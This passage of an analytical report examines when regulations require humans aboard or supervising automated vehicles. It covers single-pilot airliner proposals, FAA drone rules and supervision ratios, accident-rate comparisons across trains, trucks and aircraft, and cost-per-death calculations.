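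The commercial case for eMCO depends on long flights. Under US rules, two pilots may fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. Longer flights need a third pilot, and the longest need a fourth, so that the crew can take turns sleeping. If two pilots could take turns sleeping instead, an airline would pay one or two fewer pilots on each of these flights. Airbus worked with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific on the idea for the A350.

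Rutten and colleagues expected no such saving because they assumed that Europe's limits on flying hours would stay the same. On that assumption, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little back. The financial case thus depends on regulators letting two pilots work longer because they can sleep during an eMCO flight.

Supporters argue that better automation can make up for the missing pilot. According to Rutten and colleagues, Airbus's aims in 2022 included managing pilot drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, helping the pilot with failures, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match most of the hazards in the study, but Airbus had not explained in enough detail how it would achieve them.

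Supporters can also point out that pilots already fly alone at times. Many countries, though not the United States, allow "controlled rest", a short nap in the cockpit seat. Hilditch et al. (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline took such naps on 46% of 239 flights. But European guidance limits each nap to 45 minutes, and the sleeping pilot stays in the cockpit. eMCO would also have to match the standard of the long flights it is meant for, which normally have two pilots awake at the controls while any others rest.

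ALPA runs a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2", and its president, Jason Ambrosi, called removing pilots "a dangerous idea". The union mainly argues that a complex machine needs a second person in case the first makes a mistake or falls ill. In 2018 it opposed a proposed federal research programme on one-pilot cargo aircraft, which Congress dropped. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, says manufacturers and airlines want the change for commercial reasons. The unions also have jobs to protect, so motive is a poor guide to who is right.

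The European association also argues that one pilot means less security. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit during a toilet break and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. He was able to do this, despite the two-pilot rule, because he was alone in the cockpit. Under eMCO, every long flight would include hours with only one person there. A system that could override a suicidal pilot might solve the problem, but it would have to be safe from hackers and its own errors.

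Pilots in the experiments also said that if an airline planned a flight on the assumption that both pilots would get their sleep, and one was woken early, the crew could run out of legal working hours before reaching the destination. A first officer unsure whether to wake the captain would then have a strong reason to wait. Clear rules on when to call for help would reduce this pressure, but such rules are hard to write for a situation that keeps changing, as it did with the sick passenger.

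### Emergency automatic landing

Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot cannot fly, which is one of the things an airliner with one pilot would need to do. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on a six-seat turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, flies there around high ground and storms, and announces its plans to controllers in a synthetic voice. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It relies on satellite navigation, whereas an airliner's landing system needs radio beams from the runway.

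In effect, Autoland gives a small aircraft its own minimal risk condition.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland activated automatically, transmitted a message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator later said both pilots had been able to fly. They had left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

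The flight shows that an automatic system can land a small aircraft after a serious emergency in bad weather without anyone touching the controls. Such a system also helps with the pressure-loss problem in the European study, because it does not depend on anyone staying conscious. But this was one flight, and two healthy pilots were watching, so it did not test the system with nobody able to step in. It also does not show how the system would cope with a failure that disabled its own sensors or controls.

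An emergency system also has to meet a lower standard than a replacement for the second pilot. If the only pilot is unconscious, the plane will almost certainly crash without the system, so one that lands safely nine times in ten would save many lives. An airline that removed the second pilot would be using the same kind of system to replace someone who nearly always lands safely. It would also need a way to catch a healthy pilot's everyday mistakes, which Autoland is not designed to do.

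Airbus's DragonFly project tested similar functions on a large airliner, an A350, using systems that could divert to an airport and land automatically if the crew were incapacitated. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that such projects may stay at the research stage for years without support from regulators. The systems could still be worth installing on airliners with two pilots, since both can lose consciousness at once when cabin pressure fails.

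## Drones and the supervision ratio

Airliners need two pilots, but when the FAA began regulating small commercial drones in 2016, it required one pilot on the ground for each drone. It now proposes to let one person oversee several drones at once, and that person would no longer need a pilot certificate. The debate is over how many drones one person can watch and how to keep the drones away from people below and from other aircraft.

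### One pilot, one drone, in sight

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, covers drones of up to 55 pounds, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. The pilot must hold a remote pilot certificate, which requires a written test but no flying test. They must be able to see the drone throughout the flight and may fly only one at a time. Drones must give way to all other aircraft and normally stay below 400 feet.

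Keeping the drone in sight also lets the pilot look out for other traffic. A pilot standing in a field can usually see or hear a helicopter coming and bring the drone down. But a small drone is hard to see beyond about a mile, so a pilot inspecting a long pipeline has to keep moving along it.

### What the waivers allowed

The FAA can waive both the sight condition and the limit of one aircraft per pilot. To fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), an applicant must show, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. A pipeline operator may need 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going, according to Pilot Institute, a training company.

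A Part 107 waiver cannot let a company carry other people's goods for pay out of the pilot's sight, so delivery companies instead applied for the kind of certificate that charter airlines hold, along with exemptions from rules that make sense only with people on board. Wing, a sister company of Waymo, got the first such certificate in April 2019, and a UPS subsidiary followed that year. Many early routes still had observers on the ground watching the sky. In September 2023 the FAA allowed UPS and the delivery company Zipline to fly without them. Zipline's drones use microphones to detect approaching aircraft.

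The number of drones per pilot has varied widely. In 2024 the FAA let Hylio, a Texas manufacturer, use one pilot for up to three heavy crop-spraying drones. It has let Percepto use one pilot for up to 30 inspection drones, which are based in weatherproof boxes at industrial sites. In light shows, one pilot may launch hundreds. Matternet and other makers of delivery drones designed their systems for up to 20 aircraft per pilot, but that does not mean operators are allowed to fly that many.

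The light shows have the most drones per pilot, although their drones are not the most capable. The drones follow a fixed routine over an area closed to the public, and the pilot mainly has to decide whether to stop the whole show. A crop sprayer weighs far more, carries chemicals and works close to the ground, so a single fault needs more attention. A ratio that is safe for one kind of flight may therefore be unsafe for another.

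The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, published a comment on the new proposal in which Furchtgott-Roth pointed out that the FAA had issued thousands of exemptions without "a rash of accidents". That is some evidence that the approved flights were safe. But the FAA had selected those operators and attached conditions to each approval, so their record may not predict safety under a rule that admits many more companies.

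### How a safe ratio depends on requests for help

As one person supervises more drones, the average wait for help grows faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs a person's help once every two hours, for three minutes on average. Twenty drones would then produce ten requests an hour and keep the person busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of three minutes. With 32 drones, the person is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 12 minutes. With 40, the person has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

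A 12-minute wait is harmless if the drone has already landed somewhere safe, but a drone hovering on a nearly empty battery may not have that long. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether the drone can reach its own minimal risk condition, for example by returning to base, landing at a spot chosen in advance or releasing a parachute.

The formula also assumes that the requests are unrelated. A storm or a network failure could trigger them all at once, as with remote assistants for trucks, so a regulator learns more from testing the worst hour than from measuring the average workload.

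### Who would be responsible under Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) that would replace most individual waivers. Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company. The proposal, as quoted by Commercial UAV News, would drop pilot certificates and require each operator to have "an operations supervisor responsible for the overall safety of the operation".

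Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would make sure that flights follow the rules and that staff have the right training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the particular make and model, and five hours a year after that. Supervisors and coordinators would both undergo security vetting, which could include fingerprinting and a criminal record check.

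A photographer paid to fly a two-pound drone at a wedding must pass a federal test. Under Part 108, someone overseeing a group of 55-pound delivery drones would not need to pass one, though the company would have to train that person. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease".

Holding the company responsible makes sense where the company decides how many people to hire and how many drones each one watches. But a certificate gives an individual some independence, because a pilot who could lose it has a reason to refuse an unsafe flight. A coordinator without one has less basis for resisting a manager's instructions. The proposal would protect coordinators somewhat by limiting them to 14 working hours a day and 50 a week, with ten hours of continuous rest in every 24. A 14-hour day is still long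 for someone who mostly watches a screen, given how drowsy the lone pilots became in the A320 experiment.

### No fixed number of drones per person

Part 108 would not set a supervision ratio. Its main requirement, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), is that a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, in normal conditions and in emergencies. The manufacturer would state a ratio in the aircraft's manual, and the FAA would consider case by case any proposals to fly several drones at once.

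This approach treats the ratio partly as a feature of the design, which is reasonable because the manufacturer knows how often its drones need help. But the manufacturer also has a commercial interest in a high number, since customers will prefer drones that need fewer staff, so the figure's reliability depends heavily on the tests behind it. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, which would not certify each design in the traditional way.

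The proposal limits how many drones a company may have active under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval. A permit holder could fly up to 100 delivery drones, 25 survey drones or 10 agricultural drones, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). Larger fleets would need an operating certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a formal safety management system. The limits apply to the company, not to each coordinator. At 20 drones per person, five coordinators could run a delivery fleet of 100.

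The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the proposal as requiring coordinators only for some operators, so some flights might have none. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes cases in which one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones, and reports that some experts found the distinctions inconsistent. In such cases, the human-presence rule would require someone to be responsible for the operation but not to watch each flight.

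### Automation in place of manual control

Most human-presence rules assume that the person can take the controls, but Part 108 would largely prevent this. Coordinators would use a simplified interface to give high-level commands, such as returning to base or landing. The drone would fly itself, including keeping itself stable in bad weather or after a fault.

The restriction fits the supervision ratio, because someone who steers one drone by hand stops watching the others. A coordinator with five hours' experience also may not steer well. But DLA Piper reported in October 2025 that operators who now fly under waivers objected that the restriction would rule out traditional piloting. An inspector, for example, may want to move a drone by hand around a damaged tower. Industry groups also objected that the proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107 without giving current holders a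 clear way to move to the new system.

Software would do most of the work of keeping aircraft apart:

1. Before a flight, the operator files the blocks of airspace that the drone will use and the times it will use them.
2. An automated data service compares this plan with those of other drones, and the operator changes the plan if they overlap.
3. During the flight, the system checks whether the drone is keeping to its plan.
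4. The drone listens for signals from nearby crewed aircraft and moves out of their way.

A drone company could run its own data service or hire one that the FAA has approved.

### Stricter conditions over more people

The conditions would rise with the number of people below. Pilot Institute gives the proposed categories, each of which generally adds to the conditions of the one before:

| Category | People nearby | Main added condition |
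|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from people not involved in the flight |
| 2 | 10 or more within a mile | No radio links of the kind approved for unlicensed use |
| 3 | 25 or more within a mile | Compare flight plans with other drones in advance |
| 4 | 100 or more within half a mile | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | 2,500 or more within half a mile | Automatically detect and avoid aircraft that send no signal |

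The FAA would use national population data to categorize each area. It would still prohibit flights over concerts, sports events and crowded parks.

Part 108's requirements would also depend on a drone's weight. Under a permit, a delivery drone could weigh up to 55 pounds with its cargo, while an agricultural drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds but would be restricted to the least populated areas. At the proposed top speed of 87 knots, the heavier drone would have about as much kinetic energy as a family car at 60 mph. The requirements would therefore vary with the route and the load much more than the Crew Size Rule's do for large railroads.

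### When a crewed aircraft would have to give way

The most disputed part of Part 108 is the rule on when drones must yield to crewed aircraft. Drones would have to yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out, a transmitter many crewed aircraft carry, or through an approved portable beacon. They would also have to yield to crewed aircraft that are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over category 5 areas. In all other cases, the drone would have the right of way.

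A helicopter flying low over farmland without a beacon would have to avoid a delivery drone, whereas today the drone has to avoid the helicopter.

Pilots' groups objected strongly. Their first objection is that pilots cannot yield to a drone they have not seen, and small drones are very hard to spot from a moving aircraft. The drones would also not transmit ADS-B, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's analysis in General Aviation News (2025), so they would not appear on a cockpit display that relies on those signals.

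Traditional right-of-way rules favour the less manoeuvrable aircraft, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. The AOPA, which represents private aircraft owners and pilots, criticised the departure from that principle. Groups for balloonists, parachutists and the pilots who fight fires, spray crops and fly medical emergencies signed its submission. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Daleo reported in the magazine *Flying* that the main US airline pilots' union also feared added risk.

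The arguments for the change are cost and the small number of crewed aircraft that fly below 400 feet in the countryside. A drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but it needs cameras, radar or microphones to detect one that doesn't. Some commenters called that equipment expensive and not proven enough. Zipline's approval shows that at least one such system can satisfy the FAA, but not that every company could afford one. A portable beacon on each low-flying aircraft might cost less overall, though pilots would pay for equipment that mainly helps drone companies.

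Giving drones the right of way does not prevent a collision if the helicopter pilot cannot see the drone and the drone cannot detect the helicopter. In that case, the rule only settles who was at fault afterward. Requiring every low-flying aircraft to carry a beacon would address the danger more directly, but it would be a bigger burden. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet and decided against proposing it because of the cost.

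### The reopened comments and the GAO report

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on Part 108 addressed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). VAI, the helicopter industry's association, submitted 19 pages of comments, and more than 100 of its members endorsed or resubmitted them, according to VAI's *Part 108*.

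On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days. It asked which portable beacons were available, what standard they should meet, whether they could keep the user anonymous and whether they should warn the pilot of a failure. If a beacon failed without warning, the pilot would unknowingly lose the right of way, and the drone would lose its main way of detecting the aircraft. The FAA did not ask about supervision ratios or coordinators, and said it would disregard comments on subjects it had not asked about.

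Many earlier commenters wanted wider use of beacons, and some thought requiring them on crewed aircraft was the only workable protection. A smaller group thought drones should be responsible for detecting other aircraft. The FAA's questions suggest it was looking more closely at beacons, but they do not show what it decided.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its February report, *Transforming Aviation* (2026), found that the FAA's planning did not adequately address how drones would communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The FAA had proposed that drones detect other aircraft, but it had not identified further steps towards two-way communication, in which crewed aircraft would also receive information from drones. The GAO recommended that the FAA set technical milestones and specify what federal agencies and others should each do, and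 the Department of Transportation agreed.

### Where the rule stands

As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not published the final version of Part 108. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, had held it since 10 July. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the 7 December deadline came from a 2024 law that gave the FAA 16 months from its proposal. The FAA had already missed an April 2026 deadline set by an executive order.

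If the FAA misses the December deadline too, the proposal does not take effect automatically, and companies would continue to rely on waivers and exemptions. The final text could also differ from the proposal, particularly on beacons and the right of way.

### Risk scores in Europe

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. In the "open" category, a drone lighter than 25 kg may fly low and within sight without individual approval. The "specific" category covers most flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which usually need approval from a national authority. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights and has requirements closer to those for ordinary aircraft.

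Applicants in the specific category commonly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. For a delivery drone up to three metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second over a suburb with a few thousand people per square kilometre, it works roughly like this:

1. The drone's size and speed and the population density give a ground-risk score of 6.
2. A parachute with strong evidence behind it can reduce the score by two, to 4.
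3. The applicant rates the chance of meeting another aircraft on a four-step scale. In this example, it is low.
4. The two results together give an assurance level from I to VI. Without the parachute, this flight would be at level V. With it, the level falls to III.
5. The level determines how much evidence the applicant must supply about the design, the procedures and the crew's training.

A final ground-risk score above 7 moves the flight into the certified category.

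The US proposal also relies on population density, but it sets fixed limits on weight and fleet size for each type of permit. The European method gives companies more credit for safety equipment and takes more work per application. It has no general maximum number of drones per pilot in the "specific" category either, but the applicant has to show that the proposed crew can manage the flights, including in emergencies.

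### EHang's aircraft with passengers and no pilot

China has approved a pilotless aircraft that carries passengers, whereas Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people. Europe puts passenger flights in the certified category.

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, has two seats, 16 rotors and no controls for passengers. It flies a programmed route while staff in a control centre monitor it and can intervene. China's aviation regulator approved the design in October 2023, after almost three years of review, and approved mass production in April 2024. In March 2025 it gave operating certificates to two companies, for sightseeing flights in Guangzhou and Hefei.

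China kept the approval-first approach in reaching this result. The existing standards assumed a pilot on board, so its regulator wrote special conditions for the aircraft and then certified the design, the factory and the operators in turn. The government also wants to develop what it calls the "low-altitude economy", so the approval reflects industrial policy as well as a judgement about safety.

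The early flight record is much too short to compare with the airlines' record. EHang had reported about 40,000 flights by the time regulators approved its design, many of them tests without passengers. Even with no fatal crash in 40,000 flights, the true fatal crash rate could plausibly be as high as one in 13,000 flights. Scheduled airlines have about one fatal accident in several million flights.

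EHang's aircraft also avoids some of the hardest problems a large pilotless airliner would face. It carries two people on short trips at low altitude, and can land vertically on a small pad within minutes. The Chinese approval shows that a regulator can accept passengers without a pilot on board, but it offers little support for removing the pilots from a 200-seat aircraft crossing an ocean.

Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is seeking FAA certification for a four-seat air taxi with no pilot on board and supervisors on the ground. Because Part 108 excludes passengers, Wisk has to use the FAA's traditional certification process.

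## How much of the difference risk explains

The proposed drone rules add conditions as more people live or gather below the flight. Across sectors, the link between risk and human presence is looser. A machine's danger is a good reason to require a person only if the person makes it safer, so the case for requiring one depends on both how much harm an accident could do and how much of that harm a person could prevent by being there.

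### The cases side by side

| Machine | Who must be present | People exposed on board / outside | Worst plausible accident | Time to react | Can it simply stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train of a large US railroad | Two crew, unless the FRA approves one | The crew / people at crossings and beside the line | Fire or toxic gas in a town, with dozens of deaths or more | Seconds at a crossing; minutes or longer after a derailment | Yes, but it may need a mile and may block crossings |
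| Driverless truck in Texas | Nobody on board | Nobody / other road users | A pile-up or a crash with a full bus | Seconds | Usually, on the shoulder |
| US airliner | Two pilots | Often 100 to 300 / people below | Death of everyone aboard | Seconds near the ground; often minutes in cruise | No |
| US charter aircraft with up to nine passenger seats | Often one pilot with an approved autopilot | About ten / people below | Death of everyone aboard | As for an airliner | No |
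| Delivery drone under the proposed US rules | For some operators, a coordinator on the ground who oversees several | Nobody / people below and in low-flying aircraft | Collision with a helicopter | Seconds | Usually, by landing |
| Driverless metro | Nobody on board; staff in a control centre | Hundreds / few people, on closed track | Fire or collision in a tunnel | Seconds if someone is on the track; longer in an evacuation | Yes, but passengers may need rescuing |

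A vehicle's ability to stop is a better predictor of whether the rules require staff on board than the number of people it carries, because it separates both kinds of crewed aircraft from everything else in the table. The number of people is a poor predictor. A busy metro train can carry more people than most airliners and needs no staff on board, while a cargo jet needs two pilots even if they are the only people in it.

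Stopping is not always quick or safe. A loaded tractor-trailer needs 20% to 40% more distance to stop than a car, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks*. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports that in 6.3% of the fatal two-vehicle crashes involving a large truck in 2024, the truck was stopped in the road. That figure includes trucks waiting in traffic as well as broken-down ones.

### Accident rates

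Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, in 329.6 billion miles of truck travel. NHTSA found that only 17% of those killed were in the truck. 70% were in other vehicles, and the rest were mostly pedestrians and cyclists.

People outside the train also account for most rail deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Pocket Guide to Transportation 2026* (2026) counts 981 deaths on US railroads in 2024 and attributes 685 to trespassing and 268 to collisions at road crossings. Only seven people died in train accidents, which include derailments and collisions between trains. Totals for the year vary with the counting method. The bureau's *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 885, and the National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* gives 954, including eight employees on duty. All three totals include passenger railroads.

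The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) recorded 829 rail accidents and 71 deaths over 89.09 million train-miles in 2025. Three of the accidents released dangerous goods, and 23 involved rolling stock moving out of control, as it did at Lac-Mégantic.

The US rail accident trend has improved since the FRA wrote the Crew Size Rule. The Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Safety Record* (2026) reports that accidents related to human factors fell by 19.7% in 2025, to 41% below their 2005 level. The FRA had pointed to a 41% rise between 2013 and 2022. These figures can both be true because they cover different periods, but neither measures what the second crew member contributes.

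The airline trade association IATA (2025) reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million airline flights worldwide in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. None of that year's 321 US civil aviation deaths involved a scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. One accident can change such a record, as in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

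Small commercial aircraft have a worse safety record than airlines. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 20 deaths on US air taxis in 2023 and none on airlines, which flew 6.56 billion aircraft-miles on domestic routes alone. How much worse depends on the unit. In older figures from Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*, scheduled commuter flights had 2.3 times the airlines' accident rate per departure but eight times the rate per flight hour. Commuter flights are short, so each hour includes more take-offs and landings.

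US aviation accident rates also leave out suicide, sabotage and other intentional acts, according to NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*. A crash like Germanwings would not raise the rate, even though pilots' unions cite preventing such crashes as one reason for having a second person in the cockpit.

### How the ranking changes with the unit

The next table converts the Canadian rail, US truck and worldwide airline figures into comparable rates. The conversion uses round numbers chosen for illustration: a freight train carries 3,500 tons for 500 miles, a truck carries 15 tons, and an airline flight covers 1,000 miles.

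| | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Deaths per billion ton-miles | Deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | 80 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Large truck | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4 from Dallas to Houston; 10 from Fort Worth to El Paso |
| Airliner | 0.6 | Not comparable | 6 |

Trains are involved in about 50 times as many deaths as trucks per vehicle-mile, but trucks are involved in about five times as many as trains per ton-mile. Texas Rail Advocates (2026), a group that campaigns for rail, reports 6.84 incidents per 100 million gross ton-miles for trucks and 0.45 for trains. That 15-to-one ratio isn't directly comparable with the ratio for deaths, because it covers incidents of all kinds and includes the weight of the vehicles.

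A truck trip has a higher expected number of deaths than an airline flight if it is longer than about 370 miles, and a lower one if it is shorter, as on the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston.

The ranking also depends on which deaths count. Train accidents accounted for only seven of the US rail deaths in 2024. US trains ran 792 million miles in 2007, the last year in *Railroad System Safety and Property Damage Data*. At that level of traffic, seven deaths would be about 0.9 per 100 million train-miles, which is lower than the rate for trucks. This comparison favors trains, because the truck figure still includes collisions that the truck driver could not have avoided.

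A regulator who wants to protect people beside the tracks would look at deaths per train, while one deciding whether freight should move by road or rail would look at deaths per ton-mile. Neither figure shows how many deaths a crew member could prevent.

### People per vehicle and people per container

A train carrying 200 containers with a crew of two has one person for every 100 containers. Moving the same containers by road takes 200 trucks and, if people drive them, 200 drivers.

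If the trucks are driverless and each remote assistant handles 20 of them, the fleet needs ten assistants. That is one person for every 20 containers, five times as many people per container as on the train. To match the train, each assistant would have to handle 100 trucks. The usual comparison, two people on a train and nobody in a truck, is per vehicle, so it doesn't show this difference.

A train also spreads the cost of a crew member over many containers, while a truck driver's cost falls on one. If a second train crew member costs $80 an hour and the train carries 200 containers, that adds 40 cents an hour per container. A truck driver at $40 an hour adds the full $40. Shippers therefore save far more per container from removing the truck driver than from removing the conductor.

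People per container measures labour, though, and is a poor guide to safety by itself. The 200 trucks can break down in 200 different places, and an assistant in a control centre can't get to any of them. The train's crew is already at the scene when something goes wrong, but a single train accident can involve all 200 containers.

### What it costs to avoid a death

A simple formula tests whether an extra person is worth the money:

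cost per death avoided = the person's hourly cost ÷ the reduction in expected deaths per hour

One benchmark for this result is the value of a statistical life, the amount an agency counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, a figure it updates for changes in prices and incomes (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021).

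The train's hourly cost of roughly $80 draws on Association of American Railroads figures, which put annual pay and benefits for employees of the largest railroads between $135,000 and almost $190,000. The other inputs are assumptions: $40 an hour for a truck safety driver, $200 an hour for an airline pilot, average speeds of 50 mph for the truck and 25 mph for the train, and airline flights of two and a half hours.

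| Extra person | Assumed cost per hour | Deaths to prevent per million hours to be worth $14.2 million each | Current deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck safety driver | $40 | 2.8 | 0.8, for US trucks with ordinary drivers |
| Second train crew member | $80 | 5.6 | 20, for Canadian trains |
| Second airline pilot | $200 | 14 | 2.4, for airlines worldwide |

If a safety driver in an automated truck prevented as many deaths as the average truck is now involved in, the driver would still cost about $49 million per death avoided. To justify the wage, the driver would have to prevent three and a half times that many deaths. Assuming an automated truck with a safety driver is as safe as an ordinary truck, this means it would have to be about four and a half times as deadly without one.

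An untested system could easily be that bad, and nobody would know until it had driven a long way. So the calculation supports having a safety driver during testing, but supports it less as the truck builds up a good record. Unlike the vetoed bills, California's permit stages follow this pattern.

The safety driver is also at risk of dying in a crash, and an empty cab removes that risk. In 2024 large trucks had 0.28 deaths among their own occupants per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Those occupants made up about a sixth of all deaths in truck crashes. But the formula leaves out injuries, and NHTSA estimates that truck crashes injured 161,201 people that year, about 30 for every death. Counting injuries would raise the estimated benefit of a safety driver who prevents crashes.

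Keeping a second crew member on a train is worth the wage only if removing them would raise Canadian rail deaths by more than a quarter. An increase that large is hard to believe if Canadian rail deaths resemble American ones, 97% of which involve trespassers or road crossings, where a second crew member rarely helps a train stop in time.

The better argument for a second person is that they might prevent a rare disaster. Preventing 47 deaths, the toll at Lac-Mégantic, is worth about $670 million at the department's value per life. That would pay for a second person over roughly 210 million train-miles. At Canada's current traffic, a second person on every train would have to prevent one such disaster about every two years and four months to justify the cost. Canada has had one in 13 years, and investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented it. A regulator could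 still decide that 47 deaths at once are worse than 47 separate ones, but would have to give each death about five times the usual weight to justify the cost.

The rule is much easier to justify if it covers only dangerous cargo. Assuming a tenth of trains carry enough of it to cause a disaster, the cost falls by nine-tenths and most of the benefit remains. Preventing one Lac-Mégantic every 23 years would then be enough to justify the cost. Canada took roughly this approach within weeks of the accident, when it ordered two-person crews for trains with tank cars of dangerous goods.

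Deaths are also only part of the harm. The East Palestine derailment killed nobody, but it forced residents out of their homes and polluted the area. If a second person shortened such events, or moved trains off blocked crossings sooner, the benefit would be larger than this formula gives. The FRA had no data to estimate either effect.

An airliner's second pilot has the highest wage and the strongest case for being required. Preventing one crash with 150 people aboard is worth a second pilot's wages over about 10.7 million flight hours. US airlines flew 19.8 million hours in 2019, according to AVweb's *Accidents Edge Up in 2019*, so second pilots would have to prevent about two crashes a year across those airlines to justify their wages.

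Rutten and colleagues cite 1980s figures showing 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airlines, or about five a year if the figures cover the whole decade. If two of those five flights would have crashed without a second pilot, that would justify having one, even without counting the mistakes a second pilot catches. A reliable automatic landing system would weaken this argument, because it could land most of those flights.

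### What a person adds

Some of a person's work is physical, such as setting hand brakes or putting out warning triangles. Someone has to be at the scene to do it, but often not immediately, and not necessarily someone who was on board. Whether a roving employee is enough depends on how far away they are and what happens before they arrive.

Recovering from a failure is harder to hand over to automation. When an aircraft's automation stops working, somebody has to understand the situation and act within seconds or minutes. A level 4 truck is designed not to need a person to do this, and a freight train's crew can usually stop the train before working out what went wrong.

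Cross-checking requires a second person who is following events, and it is more useful where automatic systems catch fewer errors. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) reported that positive train control, which stops a train before certain human errors cause an accident, covers just over 40% of the US rail network, including the main freight corridors. On the rest of the network, a second person may be the only check on a missed signal or a switch in the wrong position.

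Both authors work for the Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade association, which wants rules that allow more automation. But the association also says that new safety tools supplement experienced employees rather than replace them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A person who only watches adds less than these examples suggest. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had other work to do in a flight simulation missed far more failures of an automated system when it had been consistently reliable. More reliable automation can therefore make the people supervising it worse at catching its failures.

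The best-known example on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
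2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before braking hard, to prevent sudden stops after false alarms.
3. The safety driver had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and braked only after it.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cameras in the cars but seldom reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

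Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It returned to two when it resumed testing. A second person might have told the driver to put the phone away. A rule requiring a human in the car would have made no difference, because there already was one. Rules on attention monitoring, shift length or phone use would have addressed the failure more directly.

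The drowsy lone pilots in the A320 experiment are a more recent example, and they knew that researchers were observing them.

Remote assistance avoids part of the problem, since an assistant who answers requests doesn't have to watch an uneventful screen. But the assistant hasn't seen what led up to the request, much like the captains who needed a briefing when they returned to the A350 cockpit. Assistants can also all be busy at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis asked staff to confirm what to do. Waymo later said that the surge in requests had caused a backlog, and some of the cars sat still and added to the congestion. They had stopped safely, as level 4 vehicles should, but the number of cars per assistant, which worked on an ordinary day, was too high during the power cut.

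### The best case that the rules are consistent

Most of the cases fit the principle that a person should be on board when the machine cannot reach a safe state by itself, or when a single accident could harm many people and someone at the scene could limit the damage. Less human presence is needed where the person would cost a lot per passenger or unit of freight and would prevent little harm.

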